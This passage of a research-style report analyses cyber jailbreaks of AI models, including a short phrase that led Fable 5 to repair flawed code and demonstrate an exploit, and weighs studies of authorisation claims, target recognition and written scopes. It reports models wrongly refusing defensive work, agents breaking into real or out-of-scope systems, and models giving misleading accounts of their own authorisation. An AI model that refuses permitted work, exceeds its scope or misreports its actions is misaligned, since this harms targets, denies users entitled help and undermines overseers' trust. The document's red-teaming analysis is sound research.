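The result is much weaker evidence about what the technique might have achieved on other code. A flaw easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit can't show whether the same phrase would also have unlocked Fable 5's rarer abilities. Finding that out would have required a test on harder code. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" fairly describes the results in the report, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards would have stopped the same request if only Fable 5 could have found the flaws.

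Anthropic's description of the findings also became less reassuring as it learned or disclosed more. On 12 June it referred to a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign responses or minor findings. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration. The planted flaws that Moussouris mentions also matter, because a model might recall a publicly catalogued flaw from its training text but has to find one in newly written code itself.

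The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that at least some government experts did not see the Amazon finding as proof of a general failure.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. On 30 June Anthropic said it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the framework was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

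The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It scores low if those tools can do the same work, and high if the answers would speed up even an expert.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
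- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it. It scores high if a single prompt is enough, and low if the method takes skilled prompting and many retries.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place. A public method gets the full score, as does one so obvious that it might as well be public.

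In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria to get a level, which they may raise at their discretion but never lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

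A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The table below applies the criteria to the Amazon finding. It is an illustration based on the public accounts, not an official score.

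| Criterion | The Fable 5 case | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | The phrase worked on several flaws, but the tasks were much alike | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was three words long, but manual steps followed | Middling |
| Discoverability | Any programmer might type the phrase, and the press soon printed it | High |

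On these scores the case is CJS-0, because a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. An assessor who found even a small capability gain would also have to count the other three scores, and the high score for discoverability could then raise the level. The framework alone would therefore not have settled the June dispute. The two sides would have argued about the capability gain score, particularly whether to base it on the answers the researchers got or the ones they might have got from harder code.

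Anthropic had an interest in this part of the design, because the rule that decides the illustration uses the same argument Anthropic had made against withdrawing Fable 5. The rule is still sensible, because without it a three-word phrase that got a model to repeat a textbook could score as badly as one that helped an expert break into a bank.

Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. However, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are, set their own timetables for repairs, and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many leading models before release, so researchers with fewer connections probably have a harder time.

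Meanwhile, the government was working on its own measures. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing what leading models can do. That process would measure a model's abilities, which had worried officials in June, whereas Anthropic's scale measures the effect of a particular jailbreak.

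Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, had proposed its own common scale for rating jailbreaks, in the style of CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match Anthropic's criteria. More than four months after Fable 5 returned, the industry had a joint proposal but no established standard.

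### Was the refusal or the answer the mistake?

Fable 5 refused to review some code and then agreed to fix it. If the two requests were really for the same thing, at least one response was wrong.

The review and the repair were close to the same task. Both require the model to search the code for flaws. A review lists the flaws, and a repair changes the lines that contain them, so a competent reader could find them by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch. A repair is more useful to a defender than a list, but it gives an attacker much of the same information. Any good reason to refuse the review was also a reason to be careful about the repair.

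The categories that Anthropic published in July give one way to judge the responses. They describe what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Activity | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow |
| Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
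| Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | High-risk dual use | Block until better controls on access exist |

By this standard, refusing the review was wrong, though Anthropic had knowingly accepted such refusals for the sake of caution. Fixing the code was acceptable, at least where the flaws were simple. The exploit demonstration should have been blocked, even though it was harmless in practice because weaker models could produce it too. Anthropic called the episode routine defensive work, but under its own rules that description fits the exploit demonstration poorly.

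The model itself may not have refused. Moussouris writes that the researchers gave the review request to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the refusal may well have come from a safeguard classifier that Mythos 5 lacked. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which fits this reading. If a classifier did block the request, the case reveals little about how refusal training works inside a model, and the explanations based on opening words or refusal directions might not apply to it.

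The Fable 5 case is not a controlled test of the wording. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic says how many times the researchers tried each phrase, so the review request might also have worked on another try. A difference between the two phrases is plausible, given how Anthropic classifies the two tasks, but outsiders cannot tell how large it was.

A simple calculation helps to show when a refusal of this kind is worthwhile. Let p be the share of people sending a request who are attackers. Let h be the harm that a refusal prevents when the sender is an attacker, and b the benefit that it destroys when the sender is honest. Refusing does more good than harm when:

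p × h > (1 − p) × b

If 1% of the senders are attackers, h has to be more than 99 times as large as b, which may be true for some requests. The harm from an answer that let someone shut down a hospital could easily outweigh the benefit of 99 useful answers.

But a refusal prevents harm only if the attacker can't easily get the same help another way. In the Fable 5 case, an attacker could have changed a few words or used a weaker model, so h for the review request was probably close to zero. An honest user could also have reworded the request, which makes b smaller too. Even so, some honest users will give up after a refusal, while a determined attacker has a strong reason to try again.

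Refusing to review the code in Amazon's report was the clearer mistake, because it denied defenders a routine service and gave almost no protection. The judgement could be different for a program with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Reviewing or repairing that program might give an attacker something new, and Anthropic's own policy would be to block both.

Neither phrase shows which of these situations applies. The situations differ in the code and in what the model finds there, so a developer who relies on the name of the task will sometimes allow too much and sometimes too little. Moussouris would accept both requests because she thinks the benefit to defenders is worth the risk. Anthropic instead blocked the repair technique as well, which made its treatment of the two requests more consistent but also led to more of the wrongful refusals that Moussouris had warned about.

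## What claiming permission does to the answer

When a model refuses a request, testers often reply that they have permission, but it is unclear whether this helps. In a student defence competition, models refused prompts that mentioned permission almost twice as often as other prompts. In a separate experiment, a researcher told four models that their attack on a server was an authorised test, and none of them refused in 400 runs. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither isolates the effect of the claim. Later tests suggest that the effect depends on the model, and that the claim can cause a refusal as well as prevent one.

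### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each prompt was a single message to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3. Because the organisers had approved the whole exercise, the researchers treated every refusal as wrongful.

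The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), at 43.8%, although this is purely defensive work. The models refused none of the requests for help reading logs.

The researchers then compared prompts with and without two features. One was attack vocabulary, a list of 11 words such as "exploit" and "payload". The other was an authorisation claim, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team.

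| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Authorisation claim | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Authorisation claim, where the prompt also had attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 50.0% is based on very few prompts. The published percentages fit 5 refusals out of 10, compared with 31 out of 108 for prompts with attack vocabulary but no claim. With only 10 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the difference in the last row may be due to chance.

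The gap between 21.8% and 11.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on a small group of prompts. Judging by the percentages, only 5% or 6% of the prompts claimed permission, or between 110 and 150 prompts.

Some of those prompts may not have included a claim of permission. The researchers searched for claims by keyword, and their list included "our network" and "defender". Defender is also the name of the antivirus program built into Windows, so they could have counted a student's question about configuring it as a claim of permission. They stopped "PowerShell", a common Windows tool, from counting as the attack word "shell", but they describe no similar step for Defender.

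They also counted refusals by matching phrases, including warnings that information could be misused. A model can give such a warning and then answer in full. When three of the researchers read 200 of the answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase matching had counted 50%. The published refusal rates are therefore probably too high. The error could also distort the comparison if it is more common in one group, and a prompt that mentions a hacking contest may well attract more warnings.

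### Rewriting the prompts without the claim

Students chose when to mention permission. They may have mentioned it mainly when a request sounded alarming, or when a model had already refused it in another conversation. Either habit would produce more refusals among prompts with a claim of permission, even if the claim itself had no effect.

Campbell and colleagues tried to rule this out by having a language model rewrite the prompts without the claims, keeping the technical request and any attack vocabulary. Refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which they present as evidence that the claims had caused some of the refusals.

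The test lacks an important control, because the paper does not report sending the original prompts a second time. It also describes the rewritten prompts as ones a model had refused. If only those prompts went back to the models, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall.

If 130 prompts contained a claim, a rate of 21.8% would mean about 28 refusals and 13.7% about 18, so the whole effect would come from about ten prompts. If each of the 28 refused prompts had a 64% chance of being refused again, resending them unchanged would also have left about 18 refusals. The claims may still have had an effect, but this test can't distinguish it from ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt.

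The rewriting also changed more than the claim of permission. In the one example the paper prints, the original mentioned a competition. The new version still mentioned a "challenge" but gave a different reason for the request. Llama refused the original and answered the new version, but it is hard to tell which change caused it to answer.

The researchers offer two reasons why claiming permission might backfire. The claim may alert the model that the request is sensitive. Or models may have learned to distrust such claims because people often make false ones when attempting a jailbreak. The researchers did not test either explanation.

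### Predicting refusals from the prompt

To find out whether particular words or the overall meaning of a prompt mattered more, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

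A classifier that used embeddings reached 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or an authorisation claim reached 0.572, not much better than guessing. The researchers concluded that refusals depend on how close a prompt's meaning is to harmful content, not simply on keywords.

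The first result supports that conclusion better than the second. Attack vocabulary appeared in only about 118 prompts, which received about 36 of the 291 refusals. It therefore appeared in 12.4% of the refused prompts and 3.9% of the answered ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC is:

0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 ≈ 0.54

A rare feature can't have a much higher AUC. Even if the models had refused every prompt with attack vocabulary, the AUC for that feature would have been only about 0.66, because most of the refused prompts contained none of the 11 words. A low AUC therefore means that these words account for few of the refusals overall, but they could still have a large effect on the prompts that contain them. The same is true of authorisation claims.

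### 400 attacks on one server

The evidence that points the other way comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem set up a server with three deliberately weak services and had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder each attack it 100 times. The models worked as agents, meaning that each model issued a command, a program ran it, and the model read the result before choosing the next one.

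Every run began with the same standing instructions, the text that an application gives a model before the conversation starts. They described the work as an authorised security assessment. If a model refused in either of the first two turns, the program would repeat the claim of authorisation and let the run continue. A later refusal would end the run.

The logs contain no refusal by any model, so the program never had a real one to overcome. Gemini broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen in 25. Qwen usually failed because it declared the job finished too early.

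However, Erdem ran no comparison without the authorisation claim. The program included two other styles of instruction, but the study did not use them. The four models might have attacked the server just as readily without any mention of permission. Erdem considers the result consistent with competing objectives, but it would be equally consistent with models that did not treat an attack on an obvious practice server as something to refuse.

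### Server errors that looked like refusals

An earlier draft of the same paper reported that Claude refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem withdrew the figure after checking the logs and finding that all the apparent refusals were server errors.

The program had recorded most failed requests to Anthropic's servers as refusals. Of 1,135 requests, 91 failed, all with the same server-overload message. These errors affected 42 of Claude's 100 runs and cut 39 of them short.

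Several details support the correction. The failures came back in about half a second on average, while real answers took between two and five seconds, so the servers probably rejected the requests before they reached the model. In one run, Claude had scanned and attacked the target server for four turns before the fifth request failed. Other developers reported the same error at the time.

The mistake could easily have become an influential finding, because a 42% refusal rate under identical instructions would have suggested that Claude's safeguards worked almost at random. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) warn in *Abliterated, but Better?* that a connection error, a missing file or an early finish does not establish that a model refused. Automated studies of agents are especially prone to this mistake because nobody reads most of the thousands of messages they produce.

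### What zero refusals in 100 runs can show

A model that never refuses in 100 runs may still refuse occasionally. If the chance of a refusal in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Zero refusals in 100 runs therefore makes a true refusal rate above 3% unlikely. Zabihi and Pelaseyed use the same calculation for an event that never occurred in 39 tests and get an upper limit of 7.39%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit. A two-sided interval is slightly wider, and Erdem gives one of 0% to 3.7% for a different behaviour that never occurred in 100 runs.

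The upper limit is weaker for Claude because server errors cut 39 of its runs short. Most of these ended after about three turns, before Claude had broken into anything, and it might have refused later, when the work moved from scanning the server to attacking it. Counting only the other 61 runs raises the upper limit to 4.8%.

Pooling all 400 runs would lower the limit to about 0.7%, but this assumes that the four models have the same refusal rate. That assumption is risky because Claude refused three times as often as Llama in the competition.

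All these limits apply only to one set of instructions and one server. Repeating a request 100 times gives a good estimate of how often the model refuses that request, but almost no information about other requests.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The difference between the requests may be enough to explain the results. A model that refuses one in eight of the students' varied requests could still accept Erdem's single request every time, whether or not the request mentioned permission. The students in the competition also chose when to claim permission, while every run in Erdem's experiment included a claim. Neither study shows how a model would have answered the same requests if only the claim had changed.

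The studies have no model in common either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered the students, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini attacked the server. The newer or smaller versions might have refused less even with the same set-up.

A model working as an agent may still refuse a request. Jones and colleagues describe an agent that refused to help a user who claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia, because it could not verify the user's permission. In their tests of agents on realistic websites, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 refused none.

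The position of the claim could matter more. Students typed their claims into ordinary messages, whereas Erdem put the claim in the standing instructions. Developers usually train models to give standing instructions more weight because they come from whoever built the application. Campbell and colleagues nevertheless feared that claims in those instructions would backfire too, and that this would hinder agents more than people because an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request.

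In a limited test, Zabihi and Pelaseyed gave agents 78 tasks that involved breaking into vulnerable web applications, with and without a sentence about permission in the standing instructions. The sentence said that the work was authorised and that the targets were isolated practice systems. With the sentence, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 24 tasks instead of 17, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 21 instead of 23. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

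These results don't suggest that a claim in the standing instructions makes agents much less useful. But the researchers measured completed tasks, not refusals, and the sentence they tested made several claims at once. None of these studies compared the same claim in the standing instructions and in the user's message, so the effect of its position is unknown.

### Tests on newer models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. The researchers tested ten models from 2026 as agents on known software flaws. For each flaw, they made three requests: to find and explain it, to write a demonstration that it was real, and to write a working exploit. Security experts rated how far each demonstration would take an attacker towards a real attack. The researchers then classed the explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, and everything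 else as risky.

A follow-up test repeated 50 of the tasks on five models, with a short statement of context added to each request. The statement described an authorised penetration test, coursework, a company's own security work or a test of AI models. With three requests per task, each model received 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones under each version of the statement.

The statements made Claude Opus 5.5 less helpful. It helped with 39 of the 73 safe requests without a statement, but with only 27 to 37 when one was added. It refused all the risky requests either way. GPT-5.6 Terra became less strict. It refused 42 of the 77 risky requests without a statement, and 16 to 39 with one. These ranges cover all four versions of the statement, not just the one about a penetration test.

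The other three models barely changed. In the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol had refused every risky request, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had refused only 5 of 1,290 requests of all kinds. An added statement did little to make the very strict model answer or the very permissive one refuse. This fits the earlier idea of a threshold, where a small change in wording matters only when a request is already close to it. Claude Opus 4.8, the third model, fits less well because it had refused some risky requests and answered others, so its responses could have shifted in either direction.

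The researchers ran each request only once, so differences of two or three requests mean little. The largest difference for GPT-5.6 Terra, 26 out of 77 requests, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Results on newer models may also have a different cause from those in the student competition. In the main test, 99.5% of refusals by closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) came from the provider's filters rather than the model's own answer. If the same was true with the added context, the statement mostly affected a safeguard classifier rather than the language model, which was also possible with Fable 5.

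Zabihi and Pelaseyed used the same version of DeepSeek as CyberDualEval, where it almost never refused security tasks. Its seven extra successes with the authorisation sentence in their experiment therefore probably had little to do with refusals.

### Lawyers get more refusals too

The clearest evidence that a claim can cause refusals comes from outside computer security. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless questions about subjects such as violence and crime, first alone and then after a sentence saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court.

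Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus all refused significantly more questions when the user claimed a legal role. The supreme court claim usually had a stronger effect than the lawyer claim. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a legal claim than after an instruction to ignore their restrictions. Qwen 3, which had refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions to begin with, hardly changed.

The effect also appeared with real documents. The researchers gave the models 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked them to extract the key information. In English, Llama refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without a claim and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. In German, the same claim raised its refusals only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Gemma almost never refused the real paragraphs, with or without the claim.

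This study avoids the main weaknesses of the competition study. The questions stayed the same, and the researchers switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so variation between tries is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not test a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a remark about the user's hobby, so some of the effect could come from adding any personal introduction rather than from the authority the user claims. All four models also have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and claiming to be a lawyer is not the same as claiming permission to attack a computer.

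Even so, the result makes the competition finding more believable, because it shows that a claim meant to reassure a model can make at least some small models refuse a harmless request. The large difference between languages also suggests that the models have not learned a general rule about authority, since the claim means the same thing in German.

### When the system confirms the permission

A model might ignore a user's claim of permission because it can't check it, yet respond properly to permission the system has confirmed. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with this kind of information, but on office work rather than hacking. For example, a user might ask the model to follow a memo that says to send a client's contact list to a colleague.

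The researchers wrote the tests in pairs. Both tests in a pair contained the same request, but the model was supposed to carry it out in one and refuse in the other. The tests differed in the information the system provided, which listed what the user was allowed to do and showed whether the system had verified the author of a document.

With information about permission, the models handled both halves correctly in 49% of the pairs. Without it, the two halves looked identical, and the models got both right only by luck, in 5.8% of the pairs. Models can therefore use information about permission when they have been told to trust its source.

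But nearly all the improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. The models failed to complete 37% to 39% of the authorised requests on average, however much information the system supplied, including confirmation of permission. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive.

The test had no version in which users made the same claims themselves, so it can't show how much the confirmation added. It does suggest that verifying a penetration tester's contract would not be enough to end wrongful refusals, because the model would also have to treat the permission as a reason to help.

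### How much a claim should count

Campbell and colleagues count it as a failure when a claim of permission makes a model more likely to refuse. But some distrust may be reasonable, because anyone can type such a claim and some real attackers have made false ones. Whether distrust is reasonable depends on how often attackers make these claims compared with honest users.

Honest users may not claim permission very often. In the student competition, only 5% or 6% of the prompts contained such a claim, even though every student had permission. Suppose that 1% of all users are attackers, and that 5% of honest users and 20% of attackers claim permission. Out of 10,000 users, 495 honest people and 20 attackers would make the claim. A user who claimed permission would have a 3.9% chance of being an attacker, compared with 1% for users in general.

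By the formula given earlier, a refusal would be worthwhile once the harm it prevented was about 25 times the benefit it destroyed, instead of 99 times. The claim would make a cautious model somewhat more cautious, even though 96% of the people making it were telling the truth. The 20% figure is invented, and professional testers may mention their contracts much more often than students do. If honest users made the claim more often than attackers did, the claim would be a reason to help.

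A developer could also tell the model to give claims of permission no weight. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for basing refusals on the technical content of a request and not on the user's stated intent. They would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much damage it could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. An attacker would gain nothing under this policy by inventing a contract, but a tester who mentioned a real one would still be refused whenever her work required something the developer considered too dangerous for the public.

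## Judging a target by its name

The same commands can be harmless on a practice server and criminal on a hospital's. A chatbot must rely on the user to say which one it is helping to attack, but an AI agent can inspect the target before doing anything else. Jones and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI, argue that agents should base refusals partly on what they find. In their tests of eight leading models, refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of the request.

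### What an agent can check for itself

Jones and colleagues propose the Cybersecurity Refusal Framework, which starts from the observation that most models make "user-centric" refusals, which depend only on what the user typed. This works well enough in chat, where a model can tell a cake recipe from a petrol bomb recipe from the request alone.

A target's name or address can mislead an agent. If a tester builds a private practice copy of a famous website and gives it the site's real name, an agent that relies on the name will refuse to help her. An agent that relies on the address will attack somebody's live server if the address looks like a practice machine's. Under the framework, an agent should examine the target and work out what kind of system it is before deciding how to proceed, using both the evidence and the user's stated purpose.

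It sorts targets into three classes:

| Class | Targets | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Capture-the-flag servers and other plainly fake systems | Always help |
| Yellow | Everything else | Depends on the context |
| Red | Government, healthcare, the power grid and transport | Always refuse |

The red class covers areas where an attack could quickly injure people or disrupt society on a large scale. Jones and colleagues expect others to refine the classes. They acknowledge that most security work falls into the yellow class, for which they have no detailed rule yet. The classes therefore don't make it easier to judge a permitted test of an ordinary company's live website.

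### Skill multiplied by willingness

The accompanying benchmark has 29 tasks at three levels of realism, all involving websites of organisations in the red class. The 20 easy tasks use bare practice servers, each with one planted flaw and hardly any other content. The 20 medium tasks put the same flaws into detailed pages that blend into an organisation's real website. In the nine hard tasks, the agent may examine features of real websites and write a plan for testing them, but may not attack them.

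The eight models came from five American companies, and each attempted every task five times. The easy tasks produced the scores mentioned earlier, which the researchers call utility:

U = P × (1 − R)

P is the share of planted flaws that the model exploited when the server had the address of a practice machine. R is the share of tasks that it refused when the same kind of server had a real organisation's address. The server is a dummy in both cases, so every refusal in R is wrongful.

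Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of these tasks and had a utility of 74%, so its skill was about 0.74 / 0.87, or 85%. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% and had a utility of 13%, so its skill was about 0.13 / 0.15, or 87%. The two models were about equally good at the work, and refusals account for the difference in their utility. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the tasks but had a utility of 2%, because it could rarely complete them.

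The medium tasks were meant to test whether a model would decline to attack a real site, which utility does not measure.

### Refusing the toy and testing the real site

Most of the models became less careful as the sites became more realistic. A model that judged targets by their surroundings would help with the bare practice servers and be more careful with the more realistic sites.

| Model | Refused a practice server with a real site's name | Refused a realistic site | Called the realistic site live when asked |
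|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every practice server that had a real name. Like GPT-5.2, it cited the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and said the address belonged to a real website. But it refused none of the realistic sites. Jones and colleagues report in their conference abstract that six of the eight models refused 0% of the time, but their detailed results show only three never refused a realistic site.

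Even the stricter models rarely examined the target before refusing. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of 100 runs, but it had first looked into the nature of the site in only 13 of those 62. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had done so in 3 of its 21 refusals. Across all eight models, only 18 of 800 runs showed the behaviour the framework recommends, which is to examine the target and then refuse.

For the last column of the table, the researchers stopped each run after the agent first loaded the site and asked the agent whether the site seemed live or a test. Most models usually classified it as live, but few refused. When the same realistic sites appeared under the address of a practice machine, no model classified them as live more than 15% of the time, so the address seems to have influenced the answers more than the content of the pages did.

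On the hard tasks, the models recognised the site as live in 44% to 98% of cases. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these tasks, Nemotron refused 4%, and the other six models refused none. The models only had to write a plan, which may partly explain why they refused so rarely. Jones and colleagues argue that a plan is still risky, because a person could carry it out or give it to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse.

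A model that can recognise a live site when asked may not have considered the question while working, so the evidence doesn't show that the models knew they were attacking live sites and didn't care. Anthropic found a large gap between what a model recognises when asked and what it considers while working in September 2026, when it investigated several security tests in which its models had broken into real systems. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 had insisted that the internet it could reach was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly made that judgment.

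The medium sites also weren't entirely real. The pages that the agents had permission to attack belonged to the researchers, and a careful agent could have found technical signs that the site around them wasn't genuine. An agent that noticed those signs and carried on would have followed the framework correctly, but the benchmark would have counted its run as a failure to refuse. Few agents seem to have noticed the signs, since most called the site live. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an exception. It called 60% of the hard sites live but only 25% of the medium ones, by far the largest drop of any model, though the study didn't test whether it had spotted the signs.

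### Whether the scope made the difference

Jones and colleagues conclude that adding a scope and rules of engagement to a request is an extremely effective way to get models to comply. Their results are consistent with this, but the tests were not designed to isolate it. The requests for the easy tasks had no scope or rules of engagement, while the requests for the medium and hard tasks had both. The researchers added them to keep the agents on the dummy pages. The wording and the surroundings therefore changed at the same time, and two of the four possible combinations are missing:

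| | Request without a scope | Request with a scope |
|---|---|---|
| Practice server with a real site's name | 3% to 100% refused | No data |
| Realistic site | No data | 0% to 62% refused |

The more realistic site probably does not explain the drop in refusals by itself, because a model that avoids attacking real organisations should refuse more often on a realistic site than on a bare page. A nearly empty page under a famous name may have seemed suspicious, but the wording is the more likely cause.

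Besides adding a scope, the later requests described the job as a formal assessment and limited how far the agent should go. A model might be responding to the professional tone, the narrower task or the implication that somebody had given permission. The tests of authorisation claims in chat showed that such an implication can have opposite effects on different models.

In a simpler example from Linder and colleagues, three leading models refused a request to collect stored passwords from a cloud account and delete the activity logs, then complied when the same request had a different introduction. This confirms that an introduction can determine whether a model complies. However, it is a single example, and the refused version began with an openly malicious purpose, so the effect of a written scope remains unmeasured.

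### Reasons given afterwards

When Jones and colleagues asked the models after each completed task why they had gone ahead, the most common reason given was that the request set out a scope and rules of engagement. On the hard tasks, 69% of the answers also cited a defensive purpose, which the request had not mentioned. Some of the Claude models added that the user should disregard their help if the work was unauthorised. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes apologised and asked to see proof of permission, though such documents are easy to forge.

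These answers are weak evidence of why the models complied. A model asked for its reasons writes a plausible explanation from the conversation. The scope is the most obvious justification in the request, so the model would probably mention it whether or not it affected the decision. The defensive purpose may be a fair guess, since people who write rules of engagement are usually defenders, but the model could equally have made that guess after the work was done, when asked to explain it.

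Evidence that models can accurately explain their own behaviour is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict what they will do in other cases, although about 7% of explanations from leading models were highly misleading. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying changes that would reverse their own decisions. It also found that some prompts make the explanations more convincing to people but less accurate. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that models' explanations omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions.

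A model's answers about authorisation can also depend on how the question is asked. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's system in one of the tests Anthropic investigated. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked at various points whether it had authorisation. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Anthropic relied on its models' stated beliefs in its first report on these incidents, in July, and later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

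A better test would remove the scope, leave everything else unchanged and run the task again. If the models refused again, the scope would be the cause of their earlier compliance, whatever reasons their output gave.

### A limit that agents often cross

A model that accepts a written scope as permission may still ignore the scope's limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a matched comparison, which the refusal benchmark lacks. It gave eight models 30 web security tasks, each with and without a written scope, keeping the target and goal the same. By design, the agent could reach the goal of each task only by breaking the scope, so the right response was to look around within the limits and then stop.

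Adding a scope, which meant that completing the task broke the rules, cut Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 81% to 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71% to 32%. An agent could also go outside the scope without completing the task, so an AI judge read the remaining runs. With those violations included, Opus 4.8 stayed within the scope in 70% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in only 34%. The model with the best score, 87%, could complete only 12% of the tasks even without a scope.

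The researchers counted violations in 558 of the 1,440 runs with a scope, or 39%. The AI judge was somewhat too strict. A human expert who checked 50 of the runs it had flagged agreed with it on 36, which suggests that the true figure is nearer a third. The rate would probably be lower in real work, where an agent can usually make progress without breaking the rules.

Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope in two styles, a casual message and a formal brief with headings for the scope and the rules of engagement. Neither style led to consistently fewer violations, so a professional-looking scope is a poor safeguard against an agent that exceeds its limits. The study measured whether agents stayed within limits, not whether formal wording makes a model more willing to start.

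Agents also go out of scope when they work with people. In penetration tests that *Beyond Automation* (2026) examined, one model found a network outside the scope and suggested testing it. The participant chose this from the model's suggestions, and the model treated the choice as authorisation. It later identified the network as outside the original scope but kept testing it.

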